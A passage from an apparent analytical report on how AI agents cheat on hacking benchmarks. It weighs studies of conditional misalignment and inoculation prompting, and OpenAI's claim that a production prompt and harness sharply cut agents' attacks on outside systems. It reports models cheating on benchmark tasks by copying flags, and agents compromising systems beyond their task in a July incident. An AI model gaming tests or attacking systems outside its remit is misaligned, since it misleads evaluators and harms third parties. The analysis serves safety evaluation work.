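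A more serious objection is that reframing may hide the wider misbehaviour instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested models on prompts that resembled their training. For example, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation. On ordinary questions it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3 percent when the prompt asked for the answer in the form of code. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations did not reliably remove the effect in models trained on insecure code.

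Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. The models behaved well on standard questions, but prompts similar in form to the training instruction could bring the misconduct back, even when they meant the opposite. The effect was smaller but remained when the models trained on their own answers or on examples with written reasoning. These conditions are closer to how Anthropic uses the technique. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments were small and did not use reinforcement learning, so they do not show how large the effect is in Claude.

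This uncertainty matters for a hacking benchmark because the test may closely resemble the training tasks on which a model learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting also does not try to stop the cheating. If it works, a model may still copy a flag but be less inclined to harm other people. The technique might therefore have made the July incidents less serious without making benchmark scores more accurate.

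### OpenAI's production setup

The largest reported improvement came from changing the software and prompt an agent runs with, rather than its training. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency "can drop over 100x" when the model runs with a product's software and system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request. OpenAI's research tests normally use simpler, more general prompts.

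OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary in its technical report. It says in one passage that the test used ChatGPT's software and prompt, and in another that it used those of Codex, its coding product. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than the average. OpenAI gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs, so the hundredfold reduction is hard to interpret. If the original rate was 50 percent, for example, one agent in 200 would still compromise outside systems.

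The software and the prompt also changed together, so the result does not show which mattered. The prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which could explain much of the reduction. The software may have mattered too, as it did for Muse Spark 1.3 on CheatBench. It is also unclear whether the agents worked for days, as some did in July, or had messages from other agents to read. The real attack grew under these conditions.

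OpenAI does not report how many tasks the agents solved in the new setup. An agent that gives up early attacks fewer outside systems, but its results also show less of what the model can do, which the test was meant to measure. Reducing these attacks does not have to make the test less informative. On Cybench, rules against cheating raised the share of tasks that agents solved honestly. Testers might therefore be able to keep the parts of a production prompt that deal with scope and leave out those that discourage hacking in general.

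The production setup makes the agent less likely to leave its task, but it does not change the model, and a system prompt does not close any holes in the sandbox. Anyone who runs the same model without the setup, as OpenAI did in July, loses that protection.
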